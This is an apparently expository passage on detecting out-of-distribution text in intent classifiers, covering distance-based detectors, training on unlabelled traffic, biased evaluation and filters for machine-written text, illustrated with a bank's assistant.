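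Suppose an embedding is two numbers, and a batch has balance requests at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and transfer requests at (3, 0) and (3, 1). The squared distances within the two categories are 4 and 1, so $\xi$ is 4. The balance request at (2, 0) has squared distances of only 1 and 2 from the transfers, so both pairs add to the loss. Training moves this request towards the other balance request and away from the transfers.

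In effect, each category serves as outliers for the others. The method therefore assumes that whatever separates balance requests from transfers also helps separate both from everything else.

To score a new text, Zhou and colleagues use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far the text is from the nearest category centre, relative to how much ID texts normally vary in that direction. They compute the centre $\mu_j$ of each category and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how texts spread around their centres. The OOD score is then

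$$s(x) = \min_j\, (h - \mu_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_j)$$

Suppose the balance requests are centred on (0, 0) and the transfers on (10, 0). In both categories, texts have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, and the two axes are uncorrelated. For a text at $(a, b)$ near the balance centre, the score is $a^2/4 + b^2/0.25$. If the texts in each category are normally distributed, a threshold of about 6 accepts 95% of ID texts.

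| Message | Position | Ordinary distance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oddly worded balance request | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 2.25 | Accept |
| Question about eggs | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 16 | Reject |
| Question about mortgages | (1, 0.25) | 1.0 | 0.5 | Accept |

The egg question is closer to the centre than the odd balance request, but it lies in a direction along which balance requests hardly vary. The detector accepts the mortgage question because its embedding is among those of ordinary requests.

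Tightening the clusters makes the score more sensitive. If training halved both standard deviations, the score of an outlier that stayed at (4, 0) would rise from 4 to 16. But the mortgage question's score would only rise from 0.5 to 2, so the detector would still accept it. Training might also move the outliers towards the centre along with the ID texts, and then the tighter clusters wouldn't help.

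Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on two sets of film reviews, a set of questions and 20 Newsgroups, then tested each on texts from other tasks. In a harder test, they held out one class of questions or one newsgroup and used it as the outliers. The table gives FPR95, the share of outliers accepted.

| Detector | Other tasks, average | Held-out question type | Held-out newsgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
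| Top probability | 35.0% | 56.5% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 7.3% | 56.1% | 74.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, tightened clusters | 1.7% | 61.3% | 72.7% |

On texts from other tasks, the distance measure produced most of the gain, and tightening the clusters removed most of the remaining errors. The classifiers' accuracy barely changed. On held-out classes, neither step helped much, and no configuration reached an AUROC of 80%. A customer's request for an unsupported banking service is much more like a text from a held-out class than a text from another task.

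### Leaving the pretrained model alone

Uppaal and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning is necessary by measuring distances between embeddings from a pretrained RoBERTa that had not been fine-tuned. They tried the Mahalanobis distance and the distance from a text to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the ID texts. The latter distance doesn't assume that the categories have any particular shape.

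The table compares the model without fine-tuning to one fine-tuned to classify the ID text and one fine-tuned with Zhou and colleagues' method. All figures are FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance.

| ID text | Outliers | Untouched | Fine-tuned | Zhou and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.0% | 28.5% | 31.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups | News | 0.0% | 23.4% | 38.3% |
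| 20 Newsgroups | Assistant queries (CLINC150) | 0.0% | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| News, some topics | News, other topics | 93.9% | 46.7% | Not tested |

Fine-tuning made detection worse when the ID text and outliers came from different datasets. Uppaal and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that each dataset forms its own cluster before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning splits the ID cluster into one cluster per category, and outliers end up in the gaps between these clusters.

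Some of the untouched model's success may come from differences in length and format. Of the seven outlier sets tested against 20 Newsgroups, only IMDB caused any errors with either distance, and IMDB reviews are long, as newsgroup posts often are. Most of the other sets are short texts, which are easier to tell from a long post.

When the ID text and outliers came from the same news source, the model without fine-tuning embedded them in the same region, and its Mahalanobis detector accepted almost all the outliers. Fine-tuning halved that error, because learning to separate the known topics also moved some of the outliers away from them. But the detector still accepted nearly half of the outliers.

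A bank needs a fine-tuned model anyway, since the untouched one can't assign intents. Training only a final classification layer on top of the untouched model preserves its embeddings, but in one of Uppaal and colleagues' experiments this gave 61% accuracy, compared with 86% for fine-tuning the whole network. They suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. One version's AUROC on the sentence pairs was 95.5% after one pass through the newsgroup data and 91.9% after ten. The bank could instead keep both models and use the untouched one only to catch questions about eggs and football, but neither would reliably catch questions about mortgages.

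### When averages hide the difference

Systems that summarise or translate text don't sort it into categories, so researchers usually compare each text with the ID data as a whole. A common method averages the embeddings of a text's *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the mean for the ID texts.

Hofmann and colleagues show how averaging a text's token embeddings can hide an outlier. Suppose every ID text has one token embedding near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every outlier has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text then averages to about (0, 0), so a detector cannot separate outliers from ID texts by measuring the distance between averages.

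Their method, AP-OOD, learns a set of vectors and computes a different weighted average for each. For a learned vector $w$, a token with embedding $z_s$ gets the weight

$$\frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_s}}{\sum_{t} e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_t}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favours the tokens that match $w$. With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the token at (1, 1) gets 98% of the weight in an ID text. The weighted average then has a dot product of about 1.93 with $w$. In an outlier, both tokens have a dot product of 0 with $w$, so their average does too. AP-OOD squares the difference between a text's value and the value for the ID data as a whole, and adds up the results over all the learned vectors. The ID texts in this example score about 0 and the outliers about 3.7. When $\beta$ is 0, all tokens have equal weight and AP-OOD can do no better than the Mahalanobis distance.

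Hofmann and colleagues tested detectors on a summariser trained on XSUM, a dataset of BBC news stories. Among detectors trained without outliers, the best earlier one had an average FPR95 of 27.84%, compared with 4.67% for AP-OOD. The largest gain was on stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, where FPR95 fell from 74.2% to 12.9%. Because these stories are also news, telling them from BBC stories is harder than telling newsgroup posts from assistant queries.

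The improvement was much smaller for English-to-French translation, where average FPR95 fell from 77.08% to 70.37%. Three of the eight outlier sets came from the same translation competition as the ID data, and AP-OOD accepted at least 80% of the texts in each. It isn't obvious that a translation system should reject them.

Adding auxiliary outliers to AP-OOD's training helped a lot on average. With 10,000 texts from a large web corpus, its FPR95 on summarisation fell from 4.67% to 0.11%. The translation results, with 100,000 training outliers from another web corpus, were more uneven:

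| Test outliers | FPR95, no training outliers | FPR95, with training outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 80.5% | 13.7% |
| Film and television subtitles | 49.4% | 30.0% |
| Computing | 26.4% | 19.5% |
| Medicine | 62.3% | 80.5% |
| Law | 88.2% | 97.2% |
| Average of all eight sets | 70.4% | 51.3% |

This is the clearest evidence so far that training on outliers can make a text detector worse at catching some kinds of text, since the detector was otherwise much the same. Legal and medical prose may resemble the translation system's own training data more than the web pages. But the harm depends on the metric. On medical text, AUROC rose from 78.7% to 81.4%, so the ranking improved overall even though more outliers fell below the threshold. On legal text, AUROC was close to chance with or without training outliers. Judging by the average, a bank that refused to use any outliers could give up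 a large improvement to avoid a smaller loss.

Hofmann and colleagues used outliers even for the version trained without them, choosing $\beta$ and the number of learned vectors by testing each combination on a validation set of auxiliary outliers. In a separate experiment on summarisation, average FPR95 ranged from 4.0% to 18.2% across values of $\beta$ between 0.25 and 2, so a developer with no outliers to test on could easily pick a much worse setting. Zhou and colleagues chose their settings using ID data alone.

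### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

All of these methods assume that unknown text lies far from known text in some feature space. Li and colleagues argue that this assumption is fundamentally mistaken, because being far from the training data and coming from a different distribution are separate properties. Most of their evidence comes from images.

They first argue that training need not teach a classifier features that don't help it separate the known categories. They trained one on photos of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, so the two had almost the same features, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

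Even when the features contain the difference, a distance measure may give most of its weight to features that don't matter. When Li and colleagues used real outliers to choose which combinations of features a Mahalanobis detector should use, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set of outliers made the detector worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which outliers to expect can't make this choice in advance.

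Third, a perfect model of the ID data isn't always the best detector. Suppose each text is a single number, ID texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the ID data ranks texts by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly put the ID mean at a huge negative number would rank larger numbers as more suspicious, which gives an AUROC of 92.1%. It does better because −2 and 2 are equally far from 0, but only numbers around 2 are likely to be outliers. The ID data contain no information about which side the outliers are on.

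Their own test on text used confidence instead of distance. They used BART, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on MNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors based on its confidence accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from SNLI and 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset. The SNLI result is weak evidence of failure because SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so accepting its pairs may be correct. QNLI is a better test because its task is different.

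The experiments by Uppaal and colleagues allow a fuller test of the argument on text:

- **Distance measures can miss differences that are in the features.** On unseen news topics, the nearest-neighbour distance did much better than the Mahalanobis distance with the same untouched embeddings, so the Mahalanobis distance was missing information that they contained.
- **Classifiers sometimes learn more than they need.** Fine-tuning on the known topics improved detection with both distances. If a classifier learned only what separates the known topics, and that were useless for recognising new ones, fine-tuning wouldn't have helped.
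- **Pretraining supplies features that the ID labels don't.** RoBERTa had read a great deal of text before it saw any newsgroup posts, which is presumably why its untouched embeddings separate them from film reviews so well.

Li and colleagues think broad pretraining helps but doesn't solve the problem. Even their largest image model had over 5% of what they call irreducible error on a difficult set of outliers. They measured this by training a simple classifier on the model's features for both ID images and outliers. Their argument means that distance-based detection isn't guaranteed to work, but we can't use it to predict how often detection fails. For text, it seems to fail rarely when the outliers come from an unrelated source, and often when they are new topics or intents from the same source as the ID text.

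They don't recommend training on collected outliers instead. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on photos of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra "other" class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. They conclude that an extra class works only if its examples are representative of later outliers, which they consider unrealistic in many cases. They also found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images that belonged to the known categories but looked different from the training photos. A bank that trained its assistant this way might similarly find it less accurate on requests in slang. Training on ID text alone avoids this loss of accuracy.

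Finally, ID-only detectors need a threshold. The bank can choose one that accepts 95% of a sample of ID messages, but this only limits false alarms. The bank can't tell from the sample what share of outliers the detector will accept, which ranged from none to more than 90% in the experiments above. Even the limit on false alarms may not hold if the bank's staff wrote the sample messages, because real customers may phrase their requests in more varied ways, and the detector may reject far more than 5% of them.

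### Learning from unlabelled traffic

Once its assistant is running, the bank can also train a detector on its traffic without labelling it. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, describe such traffic as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{traffic}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

where $\pi$ is the fraction of traffic that is OOD. Their method, WOODS, trains a detector to accept as little of the traffic as possible, on condition that it rejects at most 5% of labelled ID examples and that the classifier stays accurate. If the detector accepts a share $a_{\text{in}}$ of ID text and $a_{\text{out}}$ of outliers, the share of traffic it accepts is

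$$(1-\pi)\,a_{\text{in}} + \pi\,a_{\text{out}}$$

The condition stops $a_{\text{in}}$ from falling below 95%. Once $a_{\text{in}}$ is down to 95%, the only way to accept less traffic is to accept fewer outliers, so the method doesn't need labels showing which messages are outliers.

Rare outliers make this difficult in practice. Suppose 2% of the bank's traffic is OOD, and the bank compares two detectors that each accept 95% of ID text. One accepts 20% of outliers and the other 60%. The first accepts 93.5% of all traffic and the second 94.3%, so a 40-point difference in outlier acceptance becomes a 0.8-point difference in overall acceptance. If the bank estimates $a_{\text{in}}$ from 1,000 labelled messages, the standard error is about 0.7 points, nearly as large as the overall difference.

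Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure. For a classifier with two categories, the detector's expected loss on outliers exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$\frac{c\,(\epsilon_n + \epsilon_m)}{\pi}$$

where $c$ is a constant, and $\epsilon_n$ and $\epsilon_m$ are error terms that shrink as the numbers of labelled ID examples and unlabelled messages grow. At 2%, dividing by $\pi$ multiplies these errors by 50. For the gaming chatbot in HINT3, where 72% of messages were out of scope, it would multiply them by only 1.4. The error terms also depend on how flexible the network is. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge that for deep networks they may not shrink at all, and rely on restrictions in their training procedure to limit this flexibility.

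They tested the method on small photographs in 100 categories, mixed with outliers that made up 10% of the traffic. In one version, later outliers came from the same source as those in the traffic. In the other, the outliers in the traffic were random images from the web, and the later ones came from five other sources. The table gives FPR95 averaged over those five sources. The *energy score* in the first row is $-\log(e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K})$, which is high when the classifier's raw scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ are all low.

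| Detector | Same source as traffic | Different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no traffic | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, no traffic | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Outlier exposure, treating all traffic as outliers | 18.9% | 73.6% |
| WOODS | 11.5% | 54.3% |

WOODS uses the energy score, so the first row is the fairest comparison. Training on unlabelled traffic removed most of the errors when later outliers came from the same source as those in the traffic, but about a quarter when they came from a different source. The detector therefore still depends on its sample of outliers. The advantage is that this sample comes from the traffic the detector receives in use, and renewing it takes almost no effort. If the bank retrained every month, questions about a new lockdown would soon be in the training data.

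The method also assumes that labelled ID examples come from the same distribution as the ID part of the traffic. This held in the experiment because Katz-Samuels and colleagues split one set of photographs in two. It may not hold for a bank whose staff wrote the training queries. If a tenth of real supported requests use phrasings that those queries lack, 10,000 messages would contain 980 such requests and 200 outliers. A detector could reject all 980 without breaking the 5% limit, because the limit applies only to the labelled queries. This would also reduce the share of traffic accepted by far more than rejecting every outlier. To prevent this, the bank would need to label some real requests and use those as its ID examples.

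Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, try to pick out the outliers first. Their method, SAL, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data.
2. For each unlabelled message, compute the *gradient*, which describes how the network's weights would have to change to fit the message better, assuming that its predicted category is right. Subtract the average gradient of the ID data.
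3. Find the direction in which these differences are largest overall, and score each message by the square of its difference along that direction.
4. Choose a threshold that about 95% of ID examples fall below, and treat every message above it as a candidate outlier.
5. Train a binary detector to separate the labelled ID data from the candidates.

The sorting relies on the idea that a familiar message requires little change to the network, while outliers tend to require larger changes in a shared direction. Du and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the sorting makes few mistakes if the traffic differs enough from the ID data and the classifier fits the ID data well. They then bound the error of the final detector. The traffic is again least likely to differ enough when outliers resemble supported requests.

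When outliers are rare, the threshold can select mostly legitimate requests. In 10,000 messages with 200 outliers, it would flag 5% of the 9,800 ID messages, or 490. Even if it also caught every outlier, 71% of the candidates would be legitimate. These are the requests with the most unusual gradients, so the detector may learn to reject unusual wording. Typical requests would instead lower its confidence in all ID text about equally and leave the ranking intact.

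On the same 100 categories of photographs, Du and colleagues report an FPR95 of 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for the best version of WOODS. *LoD* (2025) uses the same mixture of ID data and outliers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on pictures of plants, found that WOODS needed careful tuning to train stably.

The closest evidence for text is Zheng, Chen and Huang's experiment with the Bixby logs. Treating every message in the logs as an outlier hurt detection of held-out intents, but using the logs to generate artificial outliers helped slightly. WOODS limits how many in-distribution examples the detector can reject, to prevent the first outcome.

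A bank that used WOODS would probably still have to label some outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues used a set of known outliers for validation, and a bank could get a similar set only by reading its own traffic.

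## How can a detector be tested when the test outliers are also a chosen sample?

A detector trained only on banking requests still needs outliers for testing, and someone has to choose them. Lang and colleagues favour training without collected outliers because a small subset of OOD text brings selection bias. The test outliers are also a small subset, so they can be biased in the same way. A skewed test set gives developers a wrong idea of how well the detector works, though it doesn't change the detector as a skewed training set would.

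### Averages and weights

In this invented example, a detector catches 99% of outliers from each of four distant corpora, such as film reviews and news stories, and 40% of near outliers, such as mortgage questions. If its developers give the five sets equal weight, they report an average recall of

$$\frac{4 \times 99\% + 40\%}{5} = 87.2\%$$

But if 80% of the OOD messages that customers send are near outliers, the detector catches only

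$$0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 99\% = 51.8\%$$

All five measurements could be accurate. The two results differ only because the test and the customers weight the sources differently.

The weights can also change which detector looks best. Suppose a second detector catches 85% of the distant outliers and 70% of the near ones. Its average over the five sets is 82%, so it scores below the first detector on the benchmark, but it would catch 73% of the OOD text customers send. It is the better choice whenever near outliers make up more than about 32% of OOD traffic.

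At a fixed threshold, recall on a mixture of sources is the weighted average of recall on each source, and the same is true of AUROC and FPR95. A bank that knows roughly what its customers send can therefore apply its own weights to the results, if the developers published a result for each source and not just the average.

F1 scores depend on the number of outliers in the test as well as their source. Suppose a detector catches 90% of outliers and wrongly rejects 5% of ID text. With 1,000 ID texts and 1,000 outliers, its F1 score on outliers is 92%. With 1,000 ID texts and 20 outliers, it is 41%, because the 50 false alarms outnumber the 18 outliers it catches. The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the proportion of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five ID examples when they measured it, while a bank with 2% OOD traffic gets one for every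 49.

### How test outliers leak into a method

Developers often describe a detector as trained without outliers but still use outliers to make decisions about it, most commonly where to set the threshold. In the CLINC150 experiments, Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest validation score over all intents, counting "out of scope" as one more intent. The validation set had 3,000 supported queries and 100 out-of-scope ones. The validation and test queries came from different writing prompts but the same collection effort.

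The resulting thresholds worked erratically. The table gives recall on out-of-scope queries for three versions of the training data. Rasa is a platform for building chatbots.

| Classifier | 100 queries per intent | 50 per intent | 25 to 100 per intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.3% | 58.9% | 52.8% |
| MLP | 49.1% | 32.4% | 13.3% |
| Rasa | 31.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| SVM | 18.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

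If the validation score was plain accuracy, catching every outlier could raise it by only about 3 points, so a threshold that rejected almost nothing could score highest. Access to validation outliers therefore makes the result depend on how many there were and where they came from, but it doesn't guarantee a flattering result.

Some researchers have gone further and tuned their settings separately for each test source. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two earlier image methods tuned this way, and say their own results are not directly comparable with results from those methods. Hendrycks's team chose the weight of its confidence penalty using separate validation outliers.

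Lee and Kang measured how much such tuning inflates a score. When they tuned a single constant on examples from the OOD dataset used for testing, the AUROC was 0.5 points higher on ImageNet and 1.5 points higher on CIFAR-100 than when they tuned it on the other OOD datasets. Choosing the constant on one designated validation dataset barely inflated the score. The much larger gaps in their other experiments depended mainly on whether the detector's inputs contained information about which known class an example was near.

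Leakage can also happen when the tuning and test outliers are of the same kind. *OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that builds text classifiers automatically and sets their rejection threshold using gibberish, random letters arranged to look like words in a sentence. A third of the test outliers are also gibberish. The rest are queries from another dataset and held-out intents. The published F1 score pools all three, so readers can't tell how well the detector handles held-out intents, which are the hardest and the most like a bank's mortgage questions.

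Their results also bear on whether to train with outliers at all. Adding labelled outliers as an extra class lowered the F1 score on outliers for three of the four datasets, for example from 43.3% to 36.2% on banking queries, and raised it slightly on the fourth. The scores fell even though the training outliers were of the same three kinds as the test outliers. However, the versions with and without the extra class detect outliers in different ways, and the test had only about as many outliers as one large intent has examples, so a few extra false alarms could account for much of the drop.

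Finally, information about the test outliers can leak in through the choice of method. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that people usually tune detectors on held-out OOD data or pick the one with the best average over benchmarks. Suppose 20 detectors all have a true AUROC of 80%, and the choice of test sources shifts each one's benchmark score independently, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top scorer will typically get about 84%, but a bank that installs it should expect 80%.

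### Three datasets instead of two

One remedy is to use different sources of outliers for fitting and testing. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, do this with three datasets:

1. They choose one dataset as ID data and train whatever the method needs on it.
2. They use a second dataset as outliers to fit the detector. For a binary classifier this means training the whole network, while for the top softmax probability it means choosing only a threshold.
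3. They measure accuracy on an equal mix of new ID data and outliers from a third dataset.

They repeated this for every compatible combination of their image datasets, which gave 308 tests for each method. A binary classifier separated the two datasets it had trained on almost perfectly, but its accuracy averaged 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%. The methods with the most freedom to fit the second dataset tended to lose the most accuracy. No method averaged more than 78%.

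This test catches a detector that has learned to recognise one source of outliers, but it misses any weakness that none of the sources expose. If a bank fits its detector on Wikipedia and tests it on film reviews and news, a detector that merely checks whether a text is a request will pass, because those sources contain few requests. Somebody also has to choose the third dataset, and averaging over all the combinations brings back the problem of how to weight them.

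### Holding out one source at a time

A bank with outliers about mortgages, sport and cookery could train the detector without the mortgage questions, test it on them, then repeat the process for sport and cookery. A random split would be a much easier test, because mortgage questions would appear in both the training and test sets.

For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derived how much performance drops when the test source is missing from the fitting data. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average ID example to the average outlier from source $t$, after rescaling the features so that examples vary equally in every direction. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle between this vector and the average one for the other sources. A detector fitted on source $t$ separates its outliers from ID data by $\|\Delta_t\|$ standard deviations, and one fitted on the other sources separates them by $\|\Delta_t\|\cos\theta_t$.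 The loss is

$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

Suppose mortgage questions lie 2 standard deviations from banking requests, at an angle of 60° to the other outliers. The separation falls from 2 standard deviations to 1. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC falls from 92% to 76%. At 90°, the other outliers would not help and the AUROC would be 50%. Across 11 ImageNet classifiers, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.975 with the losses that Lee and Kang measured.

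The bank can calculate this only for kinds of outlier it already has. The loss also shrinks as developers add sources to the fitting data, so the result of a hold-out test depends partly on how many sources they collected.

### The worst source

Developers can report recall on the worst source alongside the average recall. In the example with distant corpora and mortgage questions, the worst-source recall is 40%. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, so the detector should catch at least 40% of any mixture of the tested sources. This minimum doesn't apply to kinds of outliers that nobody tested.

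A low score on one source may also come from faulty labels. Shaheen and Mendelson trained a detector on business news and used science and technology news as outliers. The outliers it accepted most confidently were mostly about company finances, such as a story on Intel's profits. When they swapped the two topics, it accepted business stories about phone networks and new software. Many of these texts arguably belong to both topics, so accepting them is hardly a mistake. Developers should read the outliers their detector accepts before they conclude it has failed.

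*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) searches for the worst cases instead of relying on a fixed test set to contain them. It uses a generative model to produce plausible outliers and looks for those that the detector most confidently accepts as in-distribution. This revealed weaknesses that earlier tests had missed. The method doesn't measure how often users would send such inputs, and it can find only outliers that the generator can produce.

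### A guarantee from unlabelled traffic

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to guarantee a chosen recall without labelling any outliers. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Their method needs a sample of ID text, a sample of unlabelled traffic, and the share $\pi$ of traffic that is OOD. For any threshold, let $F_{\text{in}}$, $F_{\text{out}}$ and $F_{\text{traffic}}$ be the shares of ID text, outliers and all traffic that score below it. Traffic is a mixture of ID text and outliers, so

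$$F_{\text{traffic}} = (1-\pi)F_{\text{in}} + \pi F_{\text{out}}, \qquad F_{\text{out}} = \frac{F_{\text{traffic}} - (1-\pi)F_{\text{in}}}{\pi}$$

Suppose 10% of traffic is OOD, and 95% of ID text and 86% of all traffic score below a threshold. Then $F_{\text{out}}$ is (86% − 85.5%)/0.1, or 5%, so the detector catches 95% of outliers. But if sampling error raised the traffic figure to 87%, the estimate of missed outliers would be 15%. Dividing by $\pi$ magnifies small errors, as it did with the WOODS method.

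Liu and colleagues choose the highest threshold at which the estimated share of missed outliers is at most $q$. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true share is at most $q + \epsilon$ if each sample contains more than this many examples:

$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2$$

With $q$ and $\epsilon$ both set to 5%, a bank with 2% OOD traffic would need about 8.6 million ID messages and as many unlabelled ones to guarantee a recall of 90% with 95% confidence. The HINT3 gaming chatbot, where 72% of messages were out of scope, would need about 2,800 of each. The bound is loose, but rare outliers were also difficult in a simulation. With 1% outliers and a target recall of 98%, average recall was 71% with 100 examples in each sample and 93% with 10,000.

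The guarantee holds however poor the detector's scores are, but a detector with poor scores has to reject a lot of ID text to meet it. Liu and colleagues also show that an upper bound on $\pi$ is enough, provided that outliers tend to score higher than ID text. The bound needs to be close, because in their experiments, overestimating $\pi$ by no more than one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by up to 34 points.

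The share of outliers can change after the bank sets the threshold, but the guarantee assumes that the kinds of outlier and their relative proportions stay the same. A lockdown would break this assumption. So would users who adapt their messages to get past the detector, and Liu and colleagues say their guarantee makes no sense in adversarial settings.

A bank with live traffic can more simply label a random sample of its messages. Labeling 10,000 messages takes about 28 hours and, if 2% of them are outliers, will find about 200. If the detector catches 90% of those outliers, the standard error of that catch rate is about 2 percentage points. Labeling the sample is much less work than collecting millions of ID messages, and the bank can also see which kinds of outlier the detector missed.

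### Rankings in current text benchmarks

Shaheen and Mendelson's 2026 experiments are a good test of whether detector rankings stay the same when the outliers change. Their detector learns which internal features of a language model usually follow one another from layer to layer on ID text, and flags text with unusual transitions. They compared it with the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and the original. Neither method trains on outliers. The table gives the AUROC for the smaller of their two models, with 20 Newsgroups as the ID data for all the far tests.

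| Outliers | Distance | Layer transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Far | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Far | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | Far | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Far | 91.7% | 99.8% |
| Other news topics (average of four tests) | Near | 92.0% | 76.5% |
| Written outliers (ROSTD) | Near | 95.3% | 97.3% |
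| Held-out intents (SNIPS) | Near | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Out-of-scope queries (CLINC150) | Near | 73.9% | 86.6% |

The likelihood ratio won every far test. Among the near tests, it lost all four on news topics by a wide margin and won the rest, so knowing that the outliers are near isn't enough to predict which method will win.

Which method has the higher average depends on how one counts the four news tests. If they count as one dataset, as in the table, the likelihood ratio averages 94.7% and layer transitions 92.9%. If they count separately, layer transitions average 92.7% and the likelihood ratio 89.7%.

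*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) compared eight detectors on a classifier of news headlines. ViM, which combines embeddings with the classifier's raw scores, ranked second on unseen news topics and seventh on IMDB reviews. A detector that uses the distance to the nearest training examples ranked first on all eight sets of outliers, but its AUROC was 99.8% on IMDB and 80.1% on unseen news topics.

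Models of program code show a similar pattern. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), a score based on the probability the model assigns to the code had an AUROC of 99.3% when the programming language changed. When the code came from a different period, the best score was a distance between embeddings, which reached only 67.6%. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) likewise finds that rankings of image detectors do not transfer.

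Benchmarks that separate near from far outliers still need someone to define the boundary between them. *OffTopicEval* (2025) includes a prompt for sorting questions into those within a domain, those outside it but "topically adjacent", and those with no meaningful connection to it. A different prompt could move questions between these groups and change the score on each.

### Questions to ask about a reported score

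Suppose a supplier tells the bank that its detector has an AUROC of 97%. The bank should ask:

- What is the score on each source of outliers, and which source is the worst?
- Do any of the test outliers resemble unsupported requests that a bank's customers would send?
- Which outliers did the developers use to choose the threshold, the settings and the method itself, and did those come from the same sources as the test outliers?
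- How many outliers were there for each ID text, and what share of legitimate requests does the detector reject at the threshold it will use?
- How well would a trivial rule do on the same test, such as rejecting any text longer than 30 words?

If the trivial rule also scores 97%, the test outliers were too easy to show whether the detector recognises banking requests.

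## Do filters for harmful and machine-written text face the same problem?

Suppose the bank rebuilds its assistant on a large language model that can answer almost anything. The bank now wants a filter to block harmful messages, such as requests for help with fraud. Its complaints department wants another filter to detect letters that a language model wrote.

Developers usually build filters for harmful or machine-written text by collecting examples of both classes and training a classifier to separate them. The class they want to detect is open-ended and keeps changing, because people invent new kinds of fraud and companies release new language models. The training examples of that class are whatever the developers had available, typically public datasets of harmful prompts or the output of a few current models. In these respects, building a filter is much like training an OOD detector on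 Wikipedia sentences.

But an OOD detector only has to recognise what is on the bank's list, and it can treat everything else alike. A general assistant has no such list, and the harmless messages it receives are nearly as varied as the harmful ones, so unfamiliarity isn't a good reason to block a message. Harmful text can also closely resemble ordinary text. "Move my grandmother's savings into my account" could come from a thief or from a grandson with power of attorney.

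Closeness limits every detector, however good its training data. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, give the limit for machine-written text:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \leq \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on human text and its accuracy on machine text. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that human and machine writing give to the same set of texts. If TV is 0.6, no detector can exceed 80% balanced accuracy. If models come to write exactly as people do, TV is 0 and no detector can do better than chance.

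Machine-written text is not yet very close to human text. When Ren and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the same model's output, accuracy was almost always above 89%, even on single sentences. They found detection difficult when the text came from a model whose output was not in the training data.

### When the text comes from a new model

Ren and colleagues had five language models rewrite abstracts of scientific papers from 2020. For each model, they trained a detector based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to separate that model's sentences from the human ones. They tested each detector on sentences from all five models.

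Detection rates fell sharply on text from models the detectors hadn't been trained on. For example, the detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of sentences from gpt-oss-120b. Both models had rewritten the same kind of text from the same instructions, so the drop came from the change of model, not the subject.

The drop was smaller when the two models produced similar text. To measure similarity, Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish two models' sentences using their embeddings, and treated a higher error rate as a sign that the models were more similar. Across pairs of models, this error rate had a correlation of 0.755 with how well a detector trained on one model detected text from the other.

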